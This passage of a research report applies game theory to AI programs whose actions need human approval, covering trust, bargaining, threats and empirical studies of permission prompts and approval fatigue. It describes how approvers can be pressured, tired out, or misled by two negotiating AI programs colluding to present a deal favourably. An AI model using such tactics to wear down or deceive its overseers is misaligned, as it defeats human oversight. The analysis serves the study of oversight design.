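This is a problem for approved systems, because approvers usually decide last. A manager reviewing a contract can see what the other party has signed and how much it has staked. The user also decides last in AP2, although a merchant who still has the goods loses little from a refusal. When a refusal would hurt the counterpart, the counterpart cannot protect itself by staking less, because the owner can arrange for the approver to refuse exactly when the stake is small.

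The counterpart could avoid this by hiding the size of its stake from the approver, or by requiring her decision before it chose how much to stake. But checking the terms of a deal is one of an approver's main jobs, so an owner who hid them from her would make her less useful as a safeguard, even though she would be easier to trust as a partner.

The theorem applies only if the owner controls how the approver responds to different terms. This problem does not arise if the approver sees everything but consents at the same rate whatever the stake.

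### When the owner cannot set the odds

In these examples trust fails because Bob can adjust the approval rate until Alice gains nothing. Suppose instead that Bob can't change the rate, perhaps because a regulator appoints the approver or because she follows fixed professional rules. If the approver releases 90% of payments and Alice knows this, Alice can trust the robot without paying for a prediction. She then averages 8 and Bob averages 28.

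| Fixed approval rate | Alice's average if she trusts | What happens | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | Alice trusts | 24 |
| 90% | 8 | Alice trusts | 28 |
| 85% | 2 | Alice trusts | 32 |
| 80% | −4 | Alice walks out | 0 |

Any fixed approval rate above 83.3% makes the deal worthwhile for both Alice and Bob. Bob is therefore better off with an approver he cannot influence, as long as the approver is reliable enough and Alice knows that Bob has no influence.

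Predicting the odds is useful when approvers differ and Alice doesn't know which kind she is facing. Suppose half of them release 95% of payments and the other half 60%. The average is 77.5%, so she would lose $7,000 on average if she trusted every approver. If she pays $2,000 for a prediction, she can trust the 95% approvers and walk away from the rest. She then earns $14,000 half the time, which averages $5,000 after paying for the prediction. Prediction therefore makes possible a deal that is profitable for her and for every owner with a reliable approver.

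Kovařík and colleagues cite work by Eric Chen and colleagues that distinguishes the "screening" and "disciplining" effects of simulating an AI agent. In the simple trust game, predicting the odds of approval fails to discipline an owner who chooses the approval rate, but it can still screen approvers whose rates nobody chooses.

Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, found a similar benefit from uncertainty outside the players' control. They compared contests and tournaments in which one player moves first and the other can pay to learn something about that move. In a contest, the follower can learn only the leader's effort. The leader has a single best level of effort, so the follower can work it out and never pays to look, and the leader gains no advantage from moving first. In a tournament, the follower can learn how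 well the effort turned out, as a long jumper can see how far a rival jumped. Luck affects that result, so the follower is willing to pay a small amount to see it, and moving first keeps its full value.

Variation in an approver's decisions could work like luck in a tournament. If they depend partly on things the owner does not control, a counterpart has a reason to keep checking her, and the owner has a reason to care what the counterpart will find.

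A fixed approval rate does not make the deal safe if the owner can still change the program. If the approver releases 95% of payments, Bob can write a program that proposes payment only 87.7% of the time, which brings the overall rate back down to 83.3%. Alice can read that instruction in the code, but once she has paid for her prediction, she still gains by accepting anything slightly better than 83.3%. The deal is safe only if the owner cannot change the rate at which the program and approver together release payments.

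Alice could instead commit to a rule. Both papers on prediction assume that the predictor makes the best reply to whatever it learns, and Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that this limits how widely their results apply. If Alice is a readable program, she can follow a stricter rule, such as always paying for a prediction and trusting the robot only if the approval rate is at least 95%. If Bob can read this rule, he does best to supply a rate of exactly 95%, since he then averages 24 instead of nothing. Alice averages 14 from the deal, or 12 after paying for the prediction.

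This conditional commitment works with a fallible approver and does not require knowing what she will decide in any particular case. But it depends on a threat to turn down deals that would still be worth accepting.

### What unpredictability protects

In a trust game, the predicted side wants the other to know that it will cooperate, but in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it wants to hide what it will do. Kovařík and colleagues proved in 2023 that exact prediction never benefits the predicted player in a zero-sum game, however much payoff the predictor gives up to make the prediction.

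One of their examples is a guessing game. The predicted player picks a whole number between 1 and N, and the other player tries to guess it. The guesser wins 1 from the predicted player if the guess is right and loses 1 to them if it is wrong. When N is 10, the guesser is right one time in ten, so the predicted player wins 0.8 on average. If the guesser can predict the number exactly, the guesser wins 1 every time, so that ability is worth 1.8 per game to the guesser.

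Odds prediction is useless here, because it reveals only that each number has a one in ten chance. It is also useless in every other zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player can choose its actions with odds that guarantee it the value of the game, even if the opponent knows those odds. A player that does this loses nothing to odds prediction, so the opponent has no reason to spend resources on it.

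This supports the idea that an approver can protect a system from a counterpart that has read all its code. If the counterpart can learn her tendencies but not her decision, it may be unable to exploit her in a purely competitive game. But the protection depends on her having the right tendencies. If someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who knows these odds can't predict any single round but can play paper every time, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter.

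A program can also have this protection without a human approver. As Kovařík and colleagues point out in their paper on odds prediction, it can draw random numbers from a source that its opponent cannot predict. Its owner can then set the odds precisely instead of relying on a human approver's odds to happen to be good.

Secrecy can also be essential to a venture that both sides want. In another example from the 2023 paper, one person proposes a startup that will bring each partner 100. The second partner puts the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess raises the first partner's payoff to 200 and leaves the second with −10, while a wrong guess sends the first partner to jail, with a payoff of −999.

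There are 456,976 possible passwords, so a guess will almost certainly fail and the partners can safely work together. But if the first partner can easily predict which password the second will choose, the first can profit by stealing. The second partner foresees this and turns down the startup, so the first partner's ability to predict loses them both a profitable venture. If the first partner can predict only the odds of each choice, every password looks equally likely, and the startup goes ahead.

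An approver who makes spot checks is in a similar position. Suppose a buyer orders 100 deliveries and the approver will open five of them. A supplier that knew which five could fill the other 95 with junk, and a buyer who expected this would not order. A supplier that knows only that each delivery has a 5% chance of inspection does better by being honest if getting caught costs it more than 19 times what it saves by cheating on a delivery. The buyer therefore wants the supplier to know the odds of inspection, since they deter cheating, but not which deliveries the approver will open.

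Kovařík and colleagues combined the password problem with the partial trust game to prove that predicting the odds can help where predicting exactly cannot. In the combined game, Bob can also stay out. If Alice can predict him exactly, she can steal whatever he earns, so he stays out. Both then do worse than if he had taken part and Alice had walked out. If she can predict only the odds, his password is safe and partial trust works as before, so both can profit.

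In the simple trust game, predicting the exact decision helps and predicting only its odds doesn't, but neither is better in general. Kovařík and colleagues also proved that deciding whether odds prediction would help in an arbitrary game is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large games. Designers therefore have to examine the particular kind of deal they are planning.

The 2023 paper describes a game that is unfair to one side if nobody ever predicts and unfair to the other if prediction always happens. Either side can refuse to play, so both benefit only if prediction takes some effort but not too much. An approver who is somewhat hard to predict could therefore suit both sides better than one who is completely transparent or opaque.

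Being able to predict the other player can leave even the predictor worse off. In the game below, the row player can predict the column player, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without prediction, the column player chooses Left, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the row player does. The row player answers with Down and gets 2. If the row player can predict the column player's choice without reducing its own payoff, there is another equilibrium, in which the column player chooses Right because it knows the row player will foresee this and answer with Up. The column player can commit to Right only because the row player can predict its choice, and this raises the column player's payoff from 1 to 2 while lowering the row player's from 2 to 1.

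## Threats and hard bargaining against a system that needs human consent

A counterpart that can read the lowest acceptable offer in a program's code does not need to offer more. If a person must approve the deal, the counterpart has to guess what she will accept and offer enough that she usually says yes.

### What it is worth to know the approver's minimum

Suppose a deal between the counterpart and the approved system is worth 100 in total. The counterpart proposes a split, which the approver can only accept or refuse. If she refuses, the counterpart gets nothing and her side falls back on its next best alternative. The value of that alternative is her minimum, and she accepts any offer that meets it. Her minimum is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 60.

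A counterpart that knows the minimum offers exactly that and keeps the rest. Because the minimum averages 30, the counterpart keeps 70 on average, and the approved system gains nothing over its alternative.

Now suppose the counterpart knows only the range. If it offers x, the approver accepts with probability x/60 and the counterpart keeps 100 − x, so its average payoff is

(100 − x) × x/60.

The counterpart's best offer is 50, because two numbers that add up to 100 have the largest product when they are equal. The approver accepts five times in six, so the counterpart averages 50 × 5/6 = 41.7. When she accepts, her minimum averages 25, so her side gains an average of 25 above it, or 20.8 across all offers. One time in six, her minimum is above 50 and she refuses, although a deal would have created an average of 45 more than no deal. These refusals reduce the average joint gain by 45/6 =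 7.5.

An exact model of the approver is therefore worth 28.3 to the counterpart. Of this, 20.8 comes from the approved system and 7.5 from deals that would otherwise fail.

The next table keeps the average minimum at 30 and varies how closely the counterpart can estimate it.

| What the counterpart knows about the minimum | Its best offer | Counterpart's average | Approved system's average gain | Lost in failed deals |
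|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact value | The minimum | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 20 and 40 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Between 10 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Between 0 and 60 | 50 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 7.5 |

An owner gets nearly all of the protection an approver can provide when the counterpart knows only that the approver's minimum is between 10 and 50. Making that minimum harder to estimate raises the owner's gain by only 0.8 and lowers the counterpart's by 8.3.

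The approver protects her side only if a better offer makes her more likely to consent. If she also refuses one offer in ten for reasons unrelated to the price, the counterpart's best offer is still 50, because raising it would not prevent those refusals. Both sides' gains fall by a tenth, and the approved system's gain drops from 20.8 to 18.75.

### A limit that the other side can see

An owner can do much better by publishing a binding limit. Suppose the program rejects every offer below 90 and the counterpart can check that nobody will change this. The counterpart then offers 90 and keeps 10, since it would otherwise get nothing. The approved system gains 60 on average, almost three times what it gained by hiding its minimum, and no deal fails.

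Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains how negotiators gain from such limits. In its main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, insisting on $16,000 may not work. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 is in an equally strong position, as long as the board cannot meet again for several months and the seller knows all this.

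In an approved system, the program is like a negotiating agent and the approver is like the agent's board. But many approvers would not give their program the bargaining strength that a board can give its agent. Schelling insists that the other side must be able to see the negotiator's limit, since otherwise the negotiator has given up flexibility for nothing. If an approver secretly resolves to refuse anything below 90, the counterpart still offers 50, and every deal fails.

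The limit also has to be one that can't be changed during the negotiation. Schelling's board is useful because it can't meet. If the approver is at her screen, the counterpart knows the program can ask her whether 85 would do. Even the bet has a similar weakness, because the seller could offer the other bettor a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the bettor refuses, which would leave him with nothing.

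Schelling's argument therefore supports a legible constraint. It gives an owner no reason to want an approver whom nobody can read.

Both sides can also use this tactic. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where a signed offer binds its writer before the other has read it. If both sign incompatible demands, there is no sale. In the example above, if the counterpart binds itself to keep at least 60 and the approved system binds itself to 90, no split of 100 can satisfy both.

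### Deals that somebody at home must ratify

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiations as two-level games. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each then needs consent at home, perhaps from a legislature, ministries or trade unions. The people at home can only approve or reject the deal, since any amendment reopens the negotiations. Putnam calls the set of deals they would approve the negotiator's win-set.

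An agreement has to lie in both sides' win-sets. Suppose the counterpart's ratifiers insist on keeping at least 30 of the 100. If the approver accepts 40 or more, her side can end up with anything from 40 to 70. If she insists on 60, the range narrows to 60 to 70, which is better for her side. If she insists on 75, no deal is possible. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that one capital or the other then rejected. Putnam thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that their win-sets did not overlap.

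Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking a deal. In voluntary defection, a negotiator breaks it because doing so is to their advantage. In involuntary defection, the negotiator wants to keep the deal but cannot get it ratified. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. Putnam warns that outsiders may be unable to tell the two kinds apart, and that a negotiator may present a voluntary defection as involuntary. An owner who secretly orders a refusal could do the same.

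A counterpart that doubts a deal will be ratified asks for more. Suppose it must spend 10 preparing for the deal and wants to come out 10 ahead on average. If the approver is certain to sign, the deal has to bring it 20. If there is an 80% chance she signs, the deal has to bring it 25, since 0.8 × 25 − 10 = 10. Putnam adds that the counterpart has a reason to exaggerate its doubts, because they help it get better terms.

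Uncertainty about the human approver can shift the terms of a deal in either direction. A counterpart that doesn't know how much she wants offers more, to make her approval more likely. If it doubts that she will sign at all, it asks for better terms to compensate for the risk.

A negotiator is in the ideal position when the other side believes that the negotiator's constituents will certainly ratify the proposed deal but would probably reject one slightly worse for them. Putnam calls this a "kinky" win-set. Before an economic summit in Bonn in 1978, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and later described his political difficulties to Schmidt at length. Schmidt was convinced that Carter could not free domestic oil prices at once but could do so by 1981. A program would have the same advantage if its human approver had a published limit and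 never changed it.

Creating such a belief takes some work. American officials at the same summit mostly failed to understand the political game Schmidt was playing at home, and Putnam reports that governments are generally bad at analyzing each other's internal politics.

### When a ratifier helps the negotiator

In later models, the effect of a ratifier depends on who is uncertain about what it will accept. In *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, Iida (1993) considered a negotiator who knows what the people at home will accept, facing a foreign government that doesn't. The domestic constraint may or may not make the negotiator stronger, but it does not make ratification difficult. If the negotiator is also unsure, ratification can fail, although the constrained negotiator may still do better on average than an unconstrained one. In *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*,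 Iida (1996) found that outcomes are relatively equitable when both sides face constraints at home.

This suggests that a program should know its approver's limits even if the counterpart doesn't. In the example with a total of 100, the program could then turn down an offer of 50 whenever her minimum was 55. The deal would still fail, but before the counterpart had spent anything preparing for it. A program that has to guess will sometimes agree to terms that she then rejects.

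A negotiator might also choose to create a veto where none exists. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, found that when the foreign country is unsure what the negotiator wants, the negotiator will not give a veto to an agent whose preferences are too different from the negotiator's own. This excludes only agents with extreme preferences, and surprisingly many types of agent would still receive a veto. Granting one also gives the foreign country information, which can benefit the negotiator. An owner who appoints a strict approver likewise reveals something about which deals they are willing to lose.

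In most of these models, the ratifier only compares the proposed deal with no deal. A real approver might send back an acceptable offer because she expects a better one. Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* studies ratifiers who can do this. In its model, two negotiators take turns making offers, any delay makes a deal worth less, and the ratifier prefers every possible deal to none. Earlier models imply that such a ratifier makes no difference. Humphreys found that needing her consent consistently helps the negotiator on her side, except in extreme cases where the negotiators are very impatient and the stakes are hard to divide. The effect also disappears if every player cares only about its own share. An approver who can return an offer for improvement may therefore strengthen her program's position more than one whose refusal is final.

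### How people use visible limits

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested the value of a visible limit with pairs of people dividing 12 euros. The proposer offered a split, and the responder set the smallest amount she would accept. If the offer was below that amount, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

In one version, the proposer made his offer before seeing the responder's limit. A responder who cares only about money would accept almost anything, so in theory the proposer should take all 12 euros. In another version, the proposer saw the limit first and the responder could not go below it. The responder should then, in theory, demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 he would get anyway.

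When limits were hidden, proposers took the larger share and responders often rejected small offers, even after many rounds. When limits were visible, responders asked for about half or slightly more, and in the late rounds the pairs lost almost nothing to failed deals. In another version, where both players could commit before the offer, both tended to insist on half, even though in theory a proposer gains nothing by committing.

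Visible limits helped responders, as Schelling's argument predicts, but responders claimed only about six euros when in theory they could have claimed ten. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this restraint. A program has such concerns only if somebody builds them in, so a counterpart shouldn't assume that a program with the same power would claim as little.

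In one experiment, Fershtman and Gneezy found that either player benefited from sending a delegate whose incentives the other side could see. In another, Chen and colleagues let responders set their own penalty for backing down, and proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the responder's limit credible.

### Threats

A threat is also a conditional commitment, to do harm unless the target gives in. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) trace the idea that one player's choice can depend on the other's to Schelling's essay. Schelling was most interested in threats that the threatener would rather not carry out, such as a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour, or a driver's threat to ram a car that won't yield. Once such a threat has failed, carrying it out gains nothing, so the threatener has to bind itself in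 advance.

Suppose it demands an amount D and must spend c on doing the harm if the target refuses. If the target pays with probability y, the threat brings in yD − (1 − y)c on average. Threatening is therefore profitable if

y > c/(c + D).

With a demand of 30 and a cost of 10, the target has to pay more than a quarter of the time.

A readable program can show that it will never pay. A threatener that has read the code would lose 10 by threatening it, so it makes no threat. An approver who is free to pay can't show this, however determined she is. Suppose the threatener gains 30 if she pays and loses 10 if she refuses. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that she will give in, the threat is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the threatener goes ahead. When she refuses, it carries out the threat, so she keeps the money but the harm still happens.

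A target that would pay to avoid harm is better off being hard to read. Suppose the threatened harm is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 60, and the target pays any demand smaller than the harm. A threatener that can work out the harm from the target's code demands almost all of it, or about 30 on average. One that knows only the range demands some amount x, which the target pays with probability (60 − x)/60. The threatener loses 10 if the target refuses, so its average gain is x(50 − x)/60, which is largest when x is 25.

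| Target | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss | How often the harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, pays to avoid harm | 30 | 30 | Never |
| Unreadable, pays to avoid harm | 10.4 | 19.8 | 42% of the time |
| Readable, never pays | 0 | 0 | Never, since nobody threatens it |

An approver the other system can't read is therefore better for the owner than a program with an exploitable rule for giving in, but worse than a program with a visible rule against giving in.

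The last row assumes that the threatener reads the program before binding itself. Schelling points out that being obstinate does no good once a committed threat has arrived. If a threatener has already bound itself to harm everyone who refuses, a program that never gives in will be harmed.

Schelling also notes that some threats only describe what the speaker would do anyway. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries unless the price rises may be losing money on every delivery. A program that refuses every such demand would lose suppliers it needs, so an owner may want a person to judge these cases. But the more discretion this person has, the more a threatener can hope for a decision in its favor.

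An approver who can only refuse a program's actions cannot make it break a rule against paying threateners, just as she could not make it enter a market it had agreed to stay out of. The rule no longer protects against threats if she can overrule the program or pay from another account, and an approver who is also the owner can usually do both.

Schelling collected examples of institutions that protect people by taking decisions away from them. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and lock system. Time locks on bank vaults serve the same purpose, as did a rule at Yale that prevented instructors from changing recorded grades.

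If an approver must keep the power to pay, her refusals can be more believable when she has a stake in other cases. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Similarly, a firm that approves payments for thousands of systems would invite more threats against all of them if it paid even once.

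### Who has the last chance to give way

In accident law, the "last clear chance" doctrine concerns which party could still have prevented a collision after the other no longer could. Schelling argues that a bargainer gains an advantage by leaving this last chance to the other side. An approver who decides last usually has that last chance herself.

The game of Chicken shows the problem. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can give way or drive on. The payoffs below come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between AI systems.

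| | Other driver gives way | Other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Drive on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each drives on one time in ten. They then crash one time in a hundred, and each gets −0.1 on average. If one driver is instead a program that always drives on, and the other can read it, the other's best reply is to give way. The program's side then gets 1 and the other side gets −1.

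The predicted player had this same advantage in the last game of the previous section, where the ability to predict lowered the predictor's payoff from 2 to 1. Kovařík and colleagues call that game the commitment game. They add that if somebody paid the predictor a little for each prediction, it would always predict, and the equilibrium in which it gets 2 would disappear.

The same subsidy in Chicken would leave only the equilibrium that favors the predicted driver. Whether the predictor would regret this depends on which equilibrium the two would otherwise have reached. Being predictable can therefore strengthen a player's bargaining position, although in a zero-sum game it can only hurt, and it would ruin a player who relies on a secret password.

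Now suppose the program that always drives on needs a person's consent to do so. She can see the other car coming and wants to avoid a crash. If the counterpart is sure she will refuse, it drives on, and her side gets −1. Her caution makes the program's commitment worthless and benefits the counterpart.

If the counterpart is less sure that the approver will stop the program, she regains some protection. Let s be the probability that she stops it. The counterpart averages s − 10(1 − s) if it drives on and −(1 − s) if it gives way, so driving on is better only if s is above 90%. An approver who fails to intervene one time in five would therefore deter a rational counterpart. But this protection relies on a real chance of disaster, and a counterpart that overestimated her caution enough to drive on would crash one time in five.

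Human approvers look better when both programs have committed to not backing down. Clifton warns of commitment races, in which AI systems or their overseers hurry to make threats and demands binding before the other side does. In Chicken, two programs that both commit to driving on will crash, and each side gets −10. If one program needs a person's approval and she stops it, her side gets −1 and the other gets 1. Her side still loses the contest, but both sides do better than in a crash.

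Letting the programs read each other has mixed effects on such races. Clifton notes that a country watching another closely may notice an attempt to build a doomsday device before it is finished. But visibility can also encourage commitments, since a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Clifton also expects systems with humans in the loop to be hard to model as rational players, so a counterpart may not be able to estimate a figure like s with much confidence.

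### Putting pressure on the person

A counterpart that can't influence the program may try to pressure the approver. She has a job, a reputation and perhaps a family, and a threat against any of these can make her consent to something the owner would reject. If consenting costs the owner a million dollars and costs her nothing, even a small threat against her may be enough. In the calculations above, the person who decides is assumed to bear the loss, but an employed approver often doesn't.

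Negotiators are easier to threaten when they have authority over many issues. Schelling discusses trade talks in which one side tries to win concessions on cheese and cars by threatening a punitive tariff on something else. The tactic fails if the other side's representatives have no authority to discuss any other goods. A program that handles only invoices is immune to threats about anything else, because nothing in its code connects them to its decisions. A human approver lacks this immunity because she can't help understanding a threat against her.

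The pressure can also be ordinary persuasion. Putnam describes governments that lobby each other's legislators to make ratification easier. In 1977, a negotiator from the International Monetary Fund met Italian unions and left-wing leaders directly and reworked his proposal to win their support, while keeping the Fund's short-term demands. The Communists at first supported the new version but later withdrew because of divisions within their party.

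An approver may even face pressure from her own side's negotiator. Putnam observes that negotiators on opposite sides often collude, because each wants the other to get the deal ratified. Before the Bonn summit, American negotiators sometimes asked foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. Two AI programs that are both trying to reach a deal would likewise gain from presenting it favorably to the approver, so the program she depends on for information could help mislead her.

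An approver who can be frightened or deceived doesn't make a system easier to attack than the program alone, as long as nothing happens unless the program proposes it. An attacker still has to get the program to propose the harmful action, and then has to get the approver to accept it. The approver adds a new weakness if she can act without the program, or if the designers have removed checks from the program because they expect her to catch its mistakes.

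A human approver also adds a vulnerability if the attacker wants her to refuse. A rival who would profit if a deal collapsed needs only to frighten her into saying no. The program can't prevent this, because she is there so that she can refuse.

Schelling mentions that rotating watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, makes them harder to bribe and protects them from threats. An owner could pick one of several approvers at random for the same reason. An attacker who doesn't know which of ten people will decide has to threaten all of them, and any of them may report the threat.

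## How predictable human approvers are in practice

The best measurements of human approvers come from software development. Programmers now work with coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands, and many of these agents ask permission before acting, which makes the programmer the approver. A programmer who refuses a command stops only her own agent, and there is no other party to a deal at whose expense she could gain. The figures therefore measure how often people refuse for honest reasons, but not how often an approver would refuse in order to exploit a counterpart.

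### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, accept nearly every permission request. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. These requests usually concern a single command. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

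People who review finished code approve it far less often. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. In the first tenth of their reviews, these reviewers approved 28% of the time, asked for changes 11% of the time, and otherwise only left comments.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people from outside the software industry. In one version of the experiment, 34 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day and had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. They approved 94% of the 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and 40% of the 7 that went beyond them. Approval varied widely by action: 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, 35% let it read private messages,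 and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

An approval rate depends on the kind of request as well as the person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. Their decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. A counterpart that has only a person's approval rate therefore lacks most of the information needed to predict their next decision.

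### Fatigue and automatic approval

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them enough. Approval fatigue is a related problem, in which people who face many requests stop reading them.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more others. The testers were in an artificial environment and had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, but low stakes alone would not explain why the refusal rate fell as sessions went on. Anthropic also used the result to argue for replacing manual approval with its own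 automated check.

High stakes do not reliably make people more careful either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more than the others for six of the seven types. Among all respondents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none.

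Sometimes the approver can't tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Uninformative prompts contributed to the problem in 31 of them. For example, a prompt might show a routine-looking command that runs whatever code a script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

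People also change as they gain experience. The code reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed approved agents' code 28% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last, while writing 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved. A counterpart that relied on the early record would have expected too many refusals. It also could not safely assume that a particular reviewer would follow the trend, since 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

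Many approvers eventually stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. An interruption may be worse for a counterpart than a refusal at the start, because it can come after the counterpart has begun to carry out its side of a deal.

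Developers are also replacing routine human approval with AI reviewers. Anthropic began making its automated check the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would previously have required a person's approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of these and rejected seven. After the rejections, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

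A person who decides only those three cases is much harder to forecast than one who decides all 720, most of them routine.

### What a high average hides

Someone who predicts that Claude Code's users will always say yes is right 97% of the time but misses every refusal. That is good enough for a counterpart that makes thousands of small deals and can absorb occasional losses. It is much less useful for a single large commitment, because refusals may be concentrated among large commitments.

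Suppose an approver receives 1,000 proposals, of which 970 are routine and 30 are unusual. If she accepts 99% of the routine ones and a third of the unusual ones, her overall approval rate is 97%. With this report's Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, a counterpart that cooperates gains an average of 1.97 on a routine proposal. It gains an average of zero on an unusual one, because it breaks even at an approval rate of one third. A counterpart that applied the overall rate to an unusual proposal would expect to gain 1.91.

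Some evidence suggests that refusals cluster in this way. Users reject plans far more often than single commands, and Yan's participants refused most of the actions that went beyond their tasks. But most of Anthropic's testers accepted a dangerous command, even though such a request is extremely unusual. An approver who refuses the cases that look wrong when attentive may accept almost anything when tired, even on the same day.

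A tired approver who accepts whatever the program proposes is easier to predict, as the missile defence operators were in 2003, but gives the owner almost no protection.

Showing that refusals are rare also takes a lot of evidence. An approver who refuses 3% of proposals still has about a 5% chance of accepting 100 in a row. If a counterpart can find only ten comparable large deals, and the approver accepted all ten, her refusal rate on such deals could be as high as 26% by the same 5% standard. A firm may need years to accumulate ten large deals of the same kind, and by then it may have a different approver.

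### Forecasting one person's decision

A counterpart might do better with a model of the particular approver. Researchers have built several kinds of model that predict human choices, but the models' scores are hard to interpret without a baseline.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted each person's next choice from their earlier choices in the same experiment. It typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person actually made, compared with about 56% for Llama without the extra training and about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments.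 These percentages are converted from the paper's scoring rule.

This is a real improvement, and Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments unlike those in its training data. But its predictions are still far from certain. It also had a record of the same person making similar choices, often over many rounds, which few counterparts will have for an approver. A counterpart needs only the predictions, so Centaur could be useful to it without explaining how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the idea that Centaur does explain this, but grants that it appears to predict some participants' decisions well.

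Other researchers build "digital twins", language models that use personal information about someone to answer questions as that person would. In 2024, Park and colleagues made twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the US General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. A later project, Twin-2K-500, reported an accuracy of 72% and a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time.

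Detailed personal information may have contributed little to these results. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with returning Twin-2K-500 participants, on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring. Each participant's twin was given that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. A twin's score was 100% minus the gap between its answer and the person's, measured as a share of the answer scale, so a twin that answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 would score 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for models given only 14 facts such as age, sex, income and political party, and 73.4% for models given no information about the person.

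The twins were better at predicting groups than individuals. Their average answer to a question estimated the human average about as accurately as a survey of ten people would. But the correlation between a twin's answers and its human's was only about 0.20, which means the twins explained roughly 4% of the differences between people. A counterpart could use such a model to estimate how compliance officers in general would respond to a deal, but it would learn little about how a particular officer differs from the others.

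*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar result when it tested whether models could predict people's answers to personality questionnaires. Many predictions stayed close to the population average. This keeps the average error low, because most people are near the average, but the predictions are inaccurate for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 gave the most convincing individual predictions, though only for some traits. Stronger models may do better, but their accuracy will still be limited because people do not always give the same answers when asked again.

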